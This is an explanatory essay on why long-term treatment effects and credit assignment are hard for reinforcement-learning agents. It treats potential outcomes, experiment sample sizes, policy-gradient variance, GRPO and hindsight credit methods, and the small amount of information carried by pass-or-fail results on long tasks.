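# Why long-term treatment effects are hard to learn for AI systems that plan over extended horizons

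## What a long-term treatment effect is, and why a planning agent needs it

A treatment effect is the difference an action makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened under another action. A treatment can be anything that someone could either do or not do, such as prescribing a drug, cutting a price, or putting a person through job training. The effect is long-term when the outcome comes much later than the action. For example, economists want to know how job training affects earnings several years later, and whether smaller classes lead more pupils to finish high school.

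An AI system that plans far ahead needs the same kind of knowledge. To choose well between two actions today, it must know roughly how their consequences will differ at the end of the plan, which may be thousands of steps or several years away. One standard way to learn this is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores and adjusts its behaviour. Statisticians and reinforcement learning researchers use different terms for largely the same quantity.

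### Potential outcomes

Suppose a subscription firm is deciding whether to give a new customer a discount. Its profit from her over the next year would be $Y(1)$ with the discount and $Y(0)$ without it. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes, and the effect of the discount on this customer is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. The firm can observe only one of them. If it gives her the discount, no records it keeps later can show what it would have earned from her at full price.

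Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also stressed that an effect is always relative to some other cause. "The effect of the discount" is incomplete until we specify whether the alternative is no discount, a smaller one or a free month. The problem is not limited to customers. In the textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce would live another four years on the standard treatment but only one year after a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see only the four years. Similarly, a team that rewrites its software can't observe how the same year would have gone with the old code.

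Trying both actions on the same customer, one after the other, doesn't reliably show how their effects differ, because the customer may change in between. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates this with aspirin. Someone has a headache, takes nothing, and the headache stays; later the same person takes aspirin and the headache goes away. The person before and the person after are two separate units, each with one potential outcome missing, and the headache might have gone away without the aspirin. The comparison does work when we can assume that nothing relevant changes between trials. In Holland's example, flicking a light switch on and off shows what the switch does because everyone is willing to assume that the room stays the same between flicks. That assumption is hard to defend for a customer, who after a year with the firm is not much like the customer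 who signed up, and it gets harder to defend the longer the outcome takes.

The usual solution is to estimate an average effect instead of each individual's effect. The firm gives the discount to some customers but not others, then compares the two groups' mean profits. If the groups are comparable, the difference estimates the average treatment effect, $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$, where $E$ is the expected value, or the average over the whole population.

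*A First Course in Causal Inference* shows why that "if" matters with a simulation of 500 patients for whom a treatment does slight harm on average, an effect of about −0.5. A perfect doctor, who knows each patient's own effect in advance, treats only those whom the treatment will not hurt. In the resulting records, treated patients do better than untreated ones by 2.17, so the difference has the wrong sign. When a clueless doctor tosses a coin for each of the same patients, with the same potential outcomes, the difference is −0.55, which is about right.

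Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, but it doesn't shorten the wait for long-term outcomes. In the settings that *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) considers, such as job training, following participants until the outcome can be measured takes years. Experimenters can't safely stop early and use the short-term result instead, because long-term effects can be quite different from short-term ones. This difference is one of the motivations for *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022).

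*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) defines "long-term" relative to how often the decision-maker decides. For a firm that runs one campaign a year, one-year revenue can count as short-term, because the firm knows it before planning the next campaign. Three-year revenue is long-term for that firm, because it must act again before it knows that number.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

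In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the agent is in a state, which is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly zero or negative) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the horizon is the number of decisions in an episode.

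What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, sometimes with later rewards given less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the price discounts discussed below. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how its value affects the agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 steps, so the agent slightly prefers earlier rewards. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent is myopic and cares only about the next reward. When the length of the episode is fixed and known, the designer can set $\gamma = 1$ to count all rewards equally.

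The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$ for the rest of the episode. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward, so it equals the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. An agent that had the Q-values of the best possible policy would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

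### The effect as a difference of two Q-values

Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and can take action $a$ or action $b$. Treat the return as the outcome. There are then two potential outcomes, $G(a)$ and $G(b)$: the return if the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards, and the return if it takes $b$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. In any one episode the agent gets to see one of them. On average over all visits to $s$,

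$$E[G(a) - G(b) \mid s] = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b).$$

The left side is the average treatment effect of $a$ against $b$ in that state, and the right side is a difference of two Q-values. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the left side equals $E[G(a) \mid s] - E[G(b) \mid s]$. The first term, $E[G(a) \mid s]$, is the mean return if the agent took $a$ on every visit to $s$. The agent would compute $Q^\pi(s,a)$ from experience as the mean return over the visits on which it took $a$. These two quantities agree as long as those visits do not differ from the others in some way that also affects the return.

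An agent that learns from its own actions meets this condition almost automatically, since it chooses them using only the state and perhaps a random number. For this reason, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that the conditional probabilities such an agent learns are already causal. An agent that learns from someone else's records may not meet the condition, because that person, like the perfect doctor, may have acted on information missing from the state. The ordinary Q-value can then be misleading. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a third argument to the Q-function, the action the decision-maker intended, which may differ from the action taken.

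Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) reach the same result in *Direct Advantage Estimation* by starting from the statisticians' definition of an effect. Because an agent may have many actions to choose from, they compare each action with what would normally have happened, meaning the policy's average behaviour. The effect of an action on expected return is then exactly its advantage. Subtracting the advantages of two actions in the same state cancels $V^\pi(s)$ and again leaves the difference of their Q-values. In their toy example, the agent moves up for a reward of 1 or down for a reward of 0 at each step, and the choice has no influence on where it goes next. The Q-value of "up" is 1 plus the policy's expected later rewards, and the Q-value of "down" is just those later rewards. Both Q-values may be large and both shift whenever the policy changes, but the effect of going up instead of down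 is 1.

The words "and follows $\pi$ afterwards" are easy to skip over. In most tasks the effect of an action depends on what the agent does later, so there is no such thing as *the* long-term effect of a discount in month one, only its effect given how the firm will treat the customer in months two to twelve. The identity above also covers a single action at a single moment. For a treatment that goes on for some time, such as a lower price that lasts half a year, the comparison is between two whole policies. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, proved the corresponding result for a treatment that lasts $T$ periods and then stops:

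$$\text{effect} = (1-\gamma)\, E\left[\,Q^{T}(s,a_0) - Q^{0}(s,0)\,\right].$$

Here $Q^T$ is the Q-value under the policy that treats for $T$ periods, $a_0$ is that policy's first action, $Q^0$ is the Q-value under no treatment, and the average is over starting states. The factor $1-\gamma$ only converts a discounted sum into a weighted average per period. Their proof assumes that the long-term outcome is a sum of per-period outcomes, that assignment is as good as random given the starting state, that both options have some chance of occurring in every state, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Apart from the factor $1-\gamma$, the formula with $T = 1$ is the one-action identity. Other statisticians use the same idea in *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (2022), which calls its estimator of treatment effects "Differences-In-Q's".

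### Does a good planner have to know these effects?

A planning agent needs the long-term treatment effect in one sense, because an agent that reliably takes the better of two actions must behave in line with the sign of $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$. Some agents store Q-values as explicit numbers, while others consist of a neural network that turns states into actions and contains no recognizable estimate of the effect.

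An agent that copies an expert may act well over a long horizon without estimating any treatment effects itself, because its actions reflect the expert's estimates of whether those effects are positive or negative. This objection seems right for one fixed task, in which case "must have estimated" means only that someone must have, not necessarily the agent.

The objection weakens once the agent has to handle many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, meaning the probability $P$ of each next state given the current state and action. Their proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. It offers the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that", and the agent's first move gives away which of the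 two it treats as more likely to succeed. Enough such choices pin down the probabilities. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable, the error in each recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When a transition happens half the time, the behaviour of an optimal agent ($\delta = 0$) that handles 51 sub-goals is enough to estimate the transition's probability to within 0.10. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is still within about 0.14. Agents that handle longer goals must have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal behaviour gives no information about the probabilities if the agent is purely myopic, meaning it aims only at the next state.

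The theorem covers only finite, fully observed environments whose rules do not change, which excludes most businesses. It also concerns only one-step probabilities. Someone with an exact one-step model can in principle chain the steps together to compute every Q-value, and so every long-term effect, but doing the same with an approximate model may not give accurate values.

### Four things people call "long"

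*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, criticizes the loose use of "long-horizon" and defines the term by the number of sequential decisions a task requires. It distinguishes this from the time a human would need for the task, which the evaluation group METR popularized as a measure of agents' capability. Two more durations matter for learning long-term effects: how long the agent's own run takes, and the outcome delay, which is the calendar time between an action and when anyone can observe its result. The rough magnitudes below show that these four measures are only loosely related.

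| Task | Decisions | Human time | Agent's run | Outcome delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a game of chess against a program | dozens | an hour or more | seconds | seconds |
| Fixing a software fault that automatic tests can check | hundreds | a day | an hour | up to an hour |
| Offering a new customer a discount | one | a minute | under a second | twelve months |
| Placing a pupil in a small class | one | minutes | under a second | years |

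By the first two measures, the software task is long and the discount is trivial, but the discount's outcome takes far longer to appear. If a developer reports that an agent can now finish tasks that take people a day, we learn something about the agent, but not whether it can learn what a discount does to next year's profit.

The discount factor has the same ambiguity, because it applies per step rather than per unit of time. Setting $\gamma = 0.95$ makes an agent look about 20 steps ahead. That is two seconds for a robot controller that acts every tenth of a second, and 20 months for a firm that acts once a month.

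### A subscription firm and its discount

Yang and colleagues ran a real experiment of this type at *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018 the newspaper emailed a group of its existing digital subscribers to say that their price had dropped from 6.93 to 4.99 dollars a week for eight weeks. The newspaper cared about retention and revenue years later.

We can work through the difficulties with a simpler, invented example. An agent at a subscription firm decides whether to offer each new customer a discount. The state is what the firm knows about the customer at sign-up, the reward each month is the profit from that customer, and the episode lasts twelve months. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the total profit from the customer over those twelve months. In the basic version, the agent makes only this one decision, and afterwards the firm treats all customers by the same rule.

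The offer's true average effect on twelve-month profit is minus 2 euros per customer, although it looks like a success in the first month because sales rise. If customers without the offer brought in 80 euros on average, customers with it would bring in 78. A policy that makes the offer to a random half of customers would have a value of 79. The advantage would be −1 for making the offer and +1 for not making it, which is again a difference of 2.

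Each month also adds independent random variation to each customer's profit, with a standard deviation of 30 euros. If the variation is bell-shaped, profit falls within 30 euros of its average in about two months out of three. At the start, the agent doesn't know either average, the 80 or the 78. It sees each customer's monthly profits only under the action it chose, and the last of the twelve figures arrives a year after the offer.

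## How later events hide the effect of one action

The subscription firm could find out what its discount does with a plain randomized experiment. The trouble is the number of customers this takes. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give the usual rule for the size of each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome among customers who got the same treatment, and $\delta$ is the smallest effect the experiment should reliably detect. The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of reporting an effect where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $\delta$. Together they require $\delta$ to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the groups, $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives $2 \times 2.8^2 \times \sigma^2/\delta^2$, where $2 \times 2.8^2$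 is a little under 16.

If the full loss of 2 euros appeared in the first month, the variance would be $30^2 = 900$ and each group would need $16 \times 900 / 4 = 3{,}600$ customers. But the discount looks like a success in the first month, so the firm has to count all twelve. The variances of twelve independent months add up to 10,800, while the effect is still 2 euros, so each group needs $16 \times 10{,}800 / 4 = 43{,}200$ customers.

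Suppose the firm uses 3,600 per group anyway and waits the year. The standard error is then about 2.4 euros, larger than the effect. The estimate will have the wrong sign about one time in five and will be statistically significant about one time in eight. To be significant, it must be at least 4.8 euros in size, more than twice the true effect. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse, and an agent that keeps whichever action seems to have done best constantly faces it.

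Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. By the rule above, detecting a 2% rise on that site would take about 520,000 users per version. Kohavi and his colleagues repeated the comparison on three sites, with roughly two million users or more on each, and found rises of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

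The invented firm also has less noisy data than many real advertisers. Its yearly profit per customer has a standard deviation of about 104 euros, 1.3 times the mean of 80. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) found that across 25 large advertising experiments, the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly 10 times the mean. At that ratio, detecting a 5% change in sales takes 640,000 people per group. A researcher who has written about advertising returns commented on the blog Overcoming Bias that long-run effects are even harder to measure, since "you accumulate more baseline noise over longer time horizons."

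Assuming that months are independent is also optimistic. If a customer's months were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation over the year would be $12 \times 30 = 360$ euros and each group would need 518,400 customers. Real data fall between independence and perfect correlation. Kohavi (2012) describes an example from Microsoft's Bing search engine, where a key measure is the number of sessions per user. Estimates of this measure barely became more precise over 31 days, even though new users kept joining the experiment, because the standard deviation grew faster than the mean and offset the benefit of the extra users.

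### When waiting helps

Waiting makes an effect harder to detect only if the effect stops growing while the noise continues to accumulate. The table compares four actions that each cost the firm 2 euros per customer in the first month, so a test that ends after that month needs 3,600 customers per group for any of them. The monthly noise is the same as before.

| What happens after month one | Total effect by month twelve (euros) | Customers per group at month twelve |
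|---|---|---|
| No further loss | −2 | 43,200 |
| The loss halves every month | −4 | 10,800 |
| The loss stays at 2 euros a month | −24 | 300 |
| The loss grows by 10% a month | −43 | 94 |

A lasting effect is therefore easier to detect over a year than over a month, because the effect grows in proportion to time and the noise only with its square root. The fading effect takes the fewest customers to detect, 3,200, if the firm stops after two months, but by then it would have measured only 3 of the 4 euros. The last row makes a compounding effect look too easy to detect, because whatever makes an effect compound usually makes chance events compound as well. A reader who recommends the newspaper to friends multiplies the effect of the discount, but also the effect of anything unrelated that put her in a good mood.

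The firm's own discount fits none of these rows because its effect changes sign. If it brings in 8 euros in month one and loses 10 over the next eleven, the firm could detect the gain with 225 customers per group and the later loss with about 1,600. Detecting the net loss of 2 euros takes 43,200 per group, because it is a small difference between two larger effects. Many decisions that trade the present against the future have early and late effects that partly cancel in this way.

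In web experiments, effects apparently don't fade or reverse often. Kohavi could not find any experiment at Bing in which users' getting used to a change turned a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. Most of the trends that excited people in the first few days were noise, and one of his examples comes from a test in which both groups got the same product. But these experiments ran only for weeks, and some effects lasted longer than the experiments did. After one 47-day experiment, the two groups still differed for about three weeks, and the effect of a bad software fault on users was still visible three months later.

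Because the effect also depends on later actions, the result can go out of date. If the firm starts offering a rescue price to everyone who tries to cancel, the result from last year's 86,400 customers measures the effect under a policy that no longer exists. An agent that is still learning changes its policy all the time. It also usually varies its later actions at random to explore, which adds more noise.

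### Noise inside an episode

Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, splits the variance of the return into one contribution from each step. With no discounting, the average variance of the return from the first step on is

$$\sum_{k} E\left[\,\text{variance from the environment at step } k \;+\; \operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi} Q^\pi(s_k,a)\right].$$

The environment's part is luck, meaning how much the expected return changes depending on which next state happens to follow. The agent's part is how much the Q-values differ among the actions it might have picked. For the firm's single decision, nearly all the variation comes from luck. When a language model writes a mathematical proof, by contrast, nothing random happens outside the model, and its attempts end differently because it samples its own words. The choices at steps 4 to 400 are then noise when estimating the effect of step 3.

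Most current training of language-model agents uses policy gradients, which put this noise directly into the learning signal. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and training nudges $\theta$ in whatever direction raises the expected return. The basic estimator of that direction, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is called REINFORCE. For an episode with $H$ decisions and return $G$ it is

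$$\hat g = G\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in $\theta$ that would make the action taken at step $t$ more likely. REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same $G$, the return of the whole episode. If an episode goes well, all its actions become more likely, including the mistakes. This works on average because good actions occur in good episodes slightly more often than bad actions do, but the averaging takes many episodes.

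We can work this out exactly in the toy task of Pan and colleagues, where "up" earns 1, "down" earns 0 and neither affects what comes next. Suppose the task has 100 steps, and the policy has a separate adjustable number for each step and currently picks up or down with equal probability. To estimate the gradient for the first step, REINFORCE multiplies the return by $+\tfrac12$ after "up" and by $-\tfrac12$ after "down". The return is usually between 40 and 60, so one episode gives an estimate of around +25 or −25, while the true gradient is 0.25. REINFORCE needs about 10,100 episodes, or $H^2+H-1$ for $H$ steps, to bring the standard error down to the size of the true gradient.

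Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from the return can reduce the number of episodes required without introducing bias. The terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ average to zero over the policy's own choices, so any constant times them does too. With $b = 50$, the average return, the multiplier becomes the difference between the episode's return and the average, and the requirement drops from 10,100 episodes to 99 ($H-1$). The remaining noise comes from the other 99 decisions. If the agent could multiply the first term by the action's true advantage, $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, every episode would give exactly 0.25, regardless of the horizon.

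The agent doesn't know the true advantages, so it may estimate them with a second network, the critic, which it trains to predict the value $V(s)$ of each state. An action's advantage is then roughly the reward it earned, plus the critic's value for the next state, minus its value for the current one. This estimate ignores everything that happened later, but it is biased if the critic is wrong about those two states, and more episodes under the same critic won't correct it. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard method with a critic, has a setting for how much weight to give the critic's predictions relative to what actually happened.

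### One score for the whole episode

A critic for a large language model is also a large language model, so it takes a lot of compute to run and is hard to train. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model, doesn't use a critic. Instead, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose an agent tries to repair a program eight times and succeeds three times. The average reward is 0.375, so each success gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

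GRPO assigns an attempt's advantage to every step in it. If a successful repair began with an hour in the wrong file, GRPO reinforces opening that file as much as finding the fault. Because GRPO compares whole sequences of actions, it needs many repetitions to separate out the effect of any one action.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured how much harder this makes learning in two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, with one reward at the end of each episode. Their noise scale, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of its average, is roughly the number of episodes an update needs before noise stops dominating. As the horizon increased from 5 steps to 200, a factor of 40, the noise scale for GRPO rose from 13 to 533 on the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah.

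Critics helped most when episodes were scarce. On the pendulum, GRPO needed 4 episodes per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a horizon of 5, 256 at a horizon of 25, and 65,536 at a horizon of 200. Wei and colleagues also trained a language model on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. With 2,048 episodes per update, the two methods performed equally well and GRPO used less GPU time. The critic had access to the tests that would grade the agent's work, which might not be available in a real deployment.

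### Is there a law of the horizon?

The literature offers several rules for how quickly noise grows with the horizon. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives approximately linear growth, under stated assumptions, for the part of the variance that comes from adding up one term per action. Wei and colleagues prove a linear upper bound when the total reward stays between 0 and 1, and note that the standard bound grows with the cube of the horizon when rewards accumulate over the episode. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) warns of exponential growth.

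In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) denies that any "universal horizon-only multiplier" exists. The variance also depends on the baseline, on how the terms for different actions correlate, and on which episodes the policy tends to produce. That seems right, since the toy task above has three different variances at one horizon, depending only on what the agent subtracts. HalfCheetah was also 4 to 11 times as noisy as the pendulum at the same horizon.

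In an earlier passage, Zhang does not quite follow the survey's own advice. The passage gives a linear rule for the variance and concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. Even if the linear rule held, 100 times the variance means 10 times the standard deviation, so the ratio would be only 10 times worse. The factor of 100 applies to the number of episodes needed to compensate.

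The variance of a pass-or-fail reward can't grow exponentially with the length of the task, because it can never exceed ¼. But the signal can shrink exponentially. Li considers a chain of steps in which one mistake anywhere means failure. Suppose the agent gets each step right 90% of the time and wants to estimate, from complete attempts, how much better the right action is than its usual behaviour at one step. With 20 steps still to come, it needs about 720 attempts that took the right action there before the signal equals the noise. With 50 to come, it needs about 19,000. The variance of the outcome is smaller in the second case, since nearly all attempts fail, but the advantage of the right action has shrunk about 24-fold and the standard deviation of the outcome less than fivefold. Tasks in which the agent can recover from mistakes behave very differently, which is another reason to distrust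 rules based only on length.

### Working out which step mattered

If sharing one score among all the steps is the problem, the natural remedy is to give each step its own. One family of methods starts from a question in reverse: given that the episode succeeded, how likely is it that the agent took this action? Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 as hindsight credit assignment. It compares the probability of an action in hindsight with its ordinary probability under the policy, and by Bayes' rule

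$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

Suppose a household robot succeeds in 40% of its attempts from a certain spot in the kitchen. It opens the fridge in 50% of all attempts from that spot, but in 75% of the successful ones. Opening the fridge is 1.5 times as common among successful attempts as among all attempts, so the success rate after opening it is 1.5 times 40%, or 60%. Not opening it is half as common among successful attempts (25% versus 50%), so the success rate after not opening it is 20%. Opening the fridge therefore raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, provided the state includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

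If the robot estimates all the probabilities in this formula by counting its own attempts, the counts cancel and leave the plain success rate among attempts that opened the fridge, with the same noise as before. Hindsight helps only if the agent can estimate the left-hand side from something besides those counts.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model's general knowledge to assign credit to individual actions. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful result into the model's prompt, computes the probability the model now assigns to each action it took, and adds the resulting credit to GRPO's. In theory, the method should divide by the policy's ordinary probability of the action, but this is awkward to compute for free text, so HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the episode. An action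 that was already likely can therefore score well even though knowing the outcome made it no more likely. Zhang classes such scores as relative to the model, and points out that knowing how an episode ended doesn't by itself separate an action's contribution from luck.

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to an experiment. It searches a group of attempts for moments when the agent saw the same thing, and compares how the attempts went from there. If four attempts reach the same closed fridge and two open it, GiGPO compares the later returns of those two with those of the other two. The comparison leaves out everything that happened before the fridge but includes everything after it, which is a lot of noise with only a handful of attempts. Two moments can also look the same to the agent even though it did different things earlier.

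The comparison at each step concerns a specific action but is noisy, while the score for the whole episode is less noisy but doesn't show which action mattered. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two in a method called GACA. It gives the step comparison more weight where the agent assigned a low probability to its own response, on the theory that these are the steps where the agent makes a real choice.

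*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to ask a language model about hindsight. It assumes that an action always leads to the same next state. The right-hand side of the formula is then the chance of success from the next state divided by the chance from the current one. GraphHCA merges all attempts at a task into one map of states and estimates those chances by working backward from the endings. A failed attempt can still earn credit for passing through a promising state. The assumption fails badly for the subscription firm. If a customer gets a pay rise in month two and moves to a better state, the method would credit the discount for that move.

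Researchers test nearly all of these methods on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The success rates below are all for agents built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. The row for paired advantages is from *Depth Before Breadth*, by Du, Liu and colleagues (2026). They start training near the end of successful example episodes and move the starting point back, scoring the first few actions separately from the rest.

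| Method | What receives its own credit | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the whole episode | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| PPO | each step, through a critic | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GiGPO | steps taken from the same observation, plus the episode | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | each step in hindsight, plus the episode | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| Paired advantages | the opening actions and the remainder | 96.1 | 82.6 |
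| GACA | a varying mix of step and episode | 98.2 | 83.6 |

Zhu and colleagues report gains on ALFWorld of up to 24.6 points over GRPO and up to 4.7 points over the best competing method that assigns credit to individual steps.

These gaps exaggerate the effect of credit assignment. The figures come from different papers with different training budgets, and GACA's are from the best checkpoint of a single training run. GACA's own control experiments, with a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, are more informative. In those experiments, the full method reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, against a published 72.8% for GRPO. The same training set-up reached 85.9% using only the score for the whole episode, so more than half of the 24-point gap has some other cause, such as longer training. The remaining 11 points seem to come from better credit assignment. Randomly shuffling GACA's mixing weights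 among the steps of each episode lowered success to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which weights.

The episodes are also short. ALFWorld stops an agent after 50 steps, and GACA's version of WebShop stops it after 15. In Zhang's survey, typical episodes on these two benchmarks take 5 to 20 turns, compared with 20 to over 100 for repairing real software on SWE-bench and 50 to over 100 for operating a computer on OSWorld. The gap is wider when measured in tokens (word fragments), with 5,000 to 30,000 for the first two benchmarks and 100,000 to a million for the other two. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a person a day or more, and these jobs can involve hundreds of decisions.

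A lack of repeated states may be a bigger problem than length. GiGPO and GraphHCA both depend on several attempts passing through the same state. This happens easily in a text-based kitchen with a few cupboards, but two attempts at a large software project rarely pass through identical versions of the code after the first few edits. When only one attempt has visited a state, there is nothing to compare it with, so GraphHCA gives no step credit there and falls back on the score for the whole episode.

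## Why one finished attempt teaches so little

A software agent may make 500 decisions before anyone runs the tests. If nobody scores those decisions individually, the agent learns only whether its program passed, and on a long task nearly all attempts get the same result.

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $q$, and any mistake means failure. If mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability $q^H$. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task 0.7% of the time.

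Information theory measures what a result can teach by how hard it was to predict. If the chance of success is $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, a quantity called the binary entropy. A fair coin flip carries 1 bit, the most that any result with two possible values can carry. The 100-step task comes close to that, with 0.95 bits. On the 500-step task a success would be a big surprise, worth 7.2 bits, but the agent sees one only about once in 152 attempts. Each failure is worth about 0.01 bits, because it was so predictable. The average is 0.06 bits.

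| Steps (99% reliability each) | Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts per success | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.45 | 1.1 | 55% |
| 69 | 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.95 | 2.7 | 97% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.06 | 152 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0007 | 23,000 | 0.03% |

The last column matters for GRPO because the algorithm gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all have the same score. At 500 steps, this happens in 19 out of 20 groups. The 10-step task is also less informative than the 69-step one because the agent nearly always succeeds at it.

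Longer attempts also take more steps, so the 500-step task yields about 80 times less information per step than the 100-step task. Small gains in reliability have large effects. At 99.9% reliability per step, the agent would complete the 500-step task 61% of the time. But at 99%, it has very few successes from which to learn how to improve.

### Longer tasks make each step less reliable

The formula $q^H$ assumes that a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that solved 82.8% of single problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. They chained the problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. If mistakes were independent, the model should have solved 57% of chains of three and 39% of chains of five, but it solved 20% and 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues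 conclude that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Some of the gap may also arise because feeding one answer into the next problem can produce awkward numbers that the original problem didn't have.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes a cleaner test. The model Qwen3-8B multiplied and added small numbers from a list in a 24-step task and in a 48-step task that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Those results correspond to error rates per step of 0.6% and 1.4% over the shared steps.

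Recovering from errors has the opposite effect. An agent that notices a failing test and repairs its mistake can finish a job despite making dozens of errors. If $q$ counts every error, including the repaired ones, $q^H$ is far below such an agent's chance of finishing. The table above covers tasks in which the agent can't repair its errors.

### Bits per token

Most of a large language model's learning happens in pre-training, where it predicts the next token of existing text and is then given the actual one. The right answer provides more information than whether a guess was right. If four answers to a question seem equally likely, learning the correct one provides 2 bits of information, while learning whether one guess was right provides 0.81 bits on average. Reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks provides only a pass or fail result, and only after the model has written its whole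 attempt.

The philosopher Toby Ord quantified the difference in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pre-training step can teach a model at most about 16 bits, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of up to 100,000. Because text is fairly predictable, Ord estimates that the figure is around 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training data, which comes to roughly 3 bits of storage per token.

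For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from DeepSeek's R1. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. With more than 10,000 tokens per attempt and at most 1 bit of information at the end, the model gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. The rate is even lower for agents. METR let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

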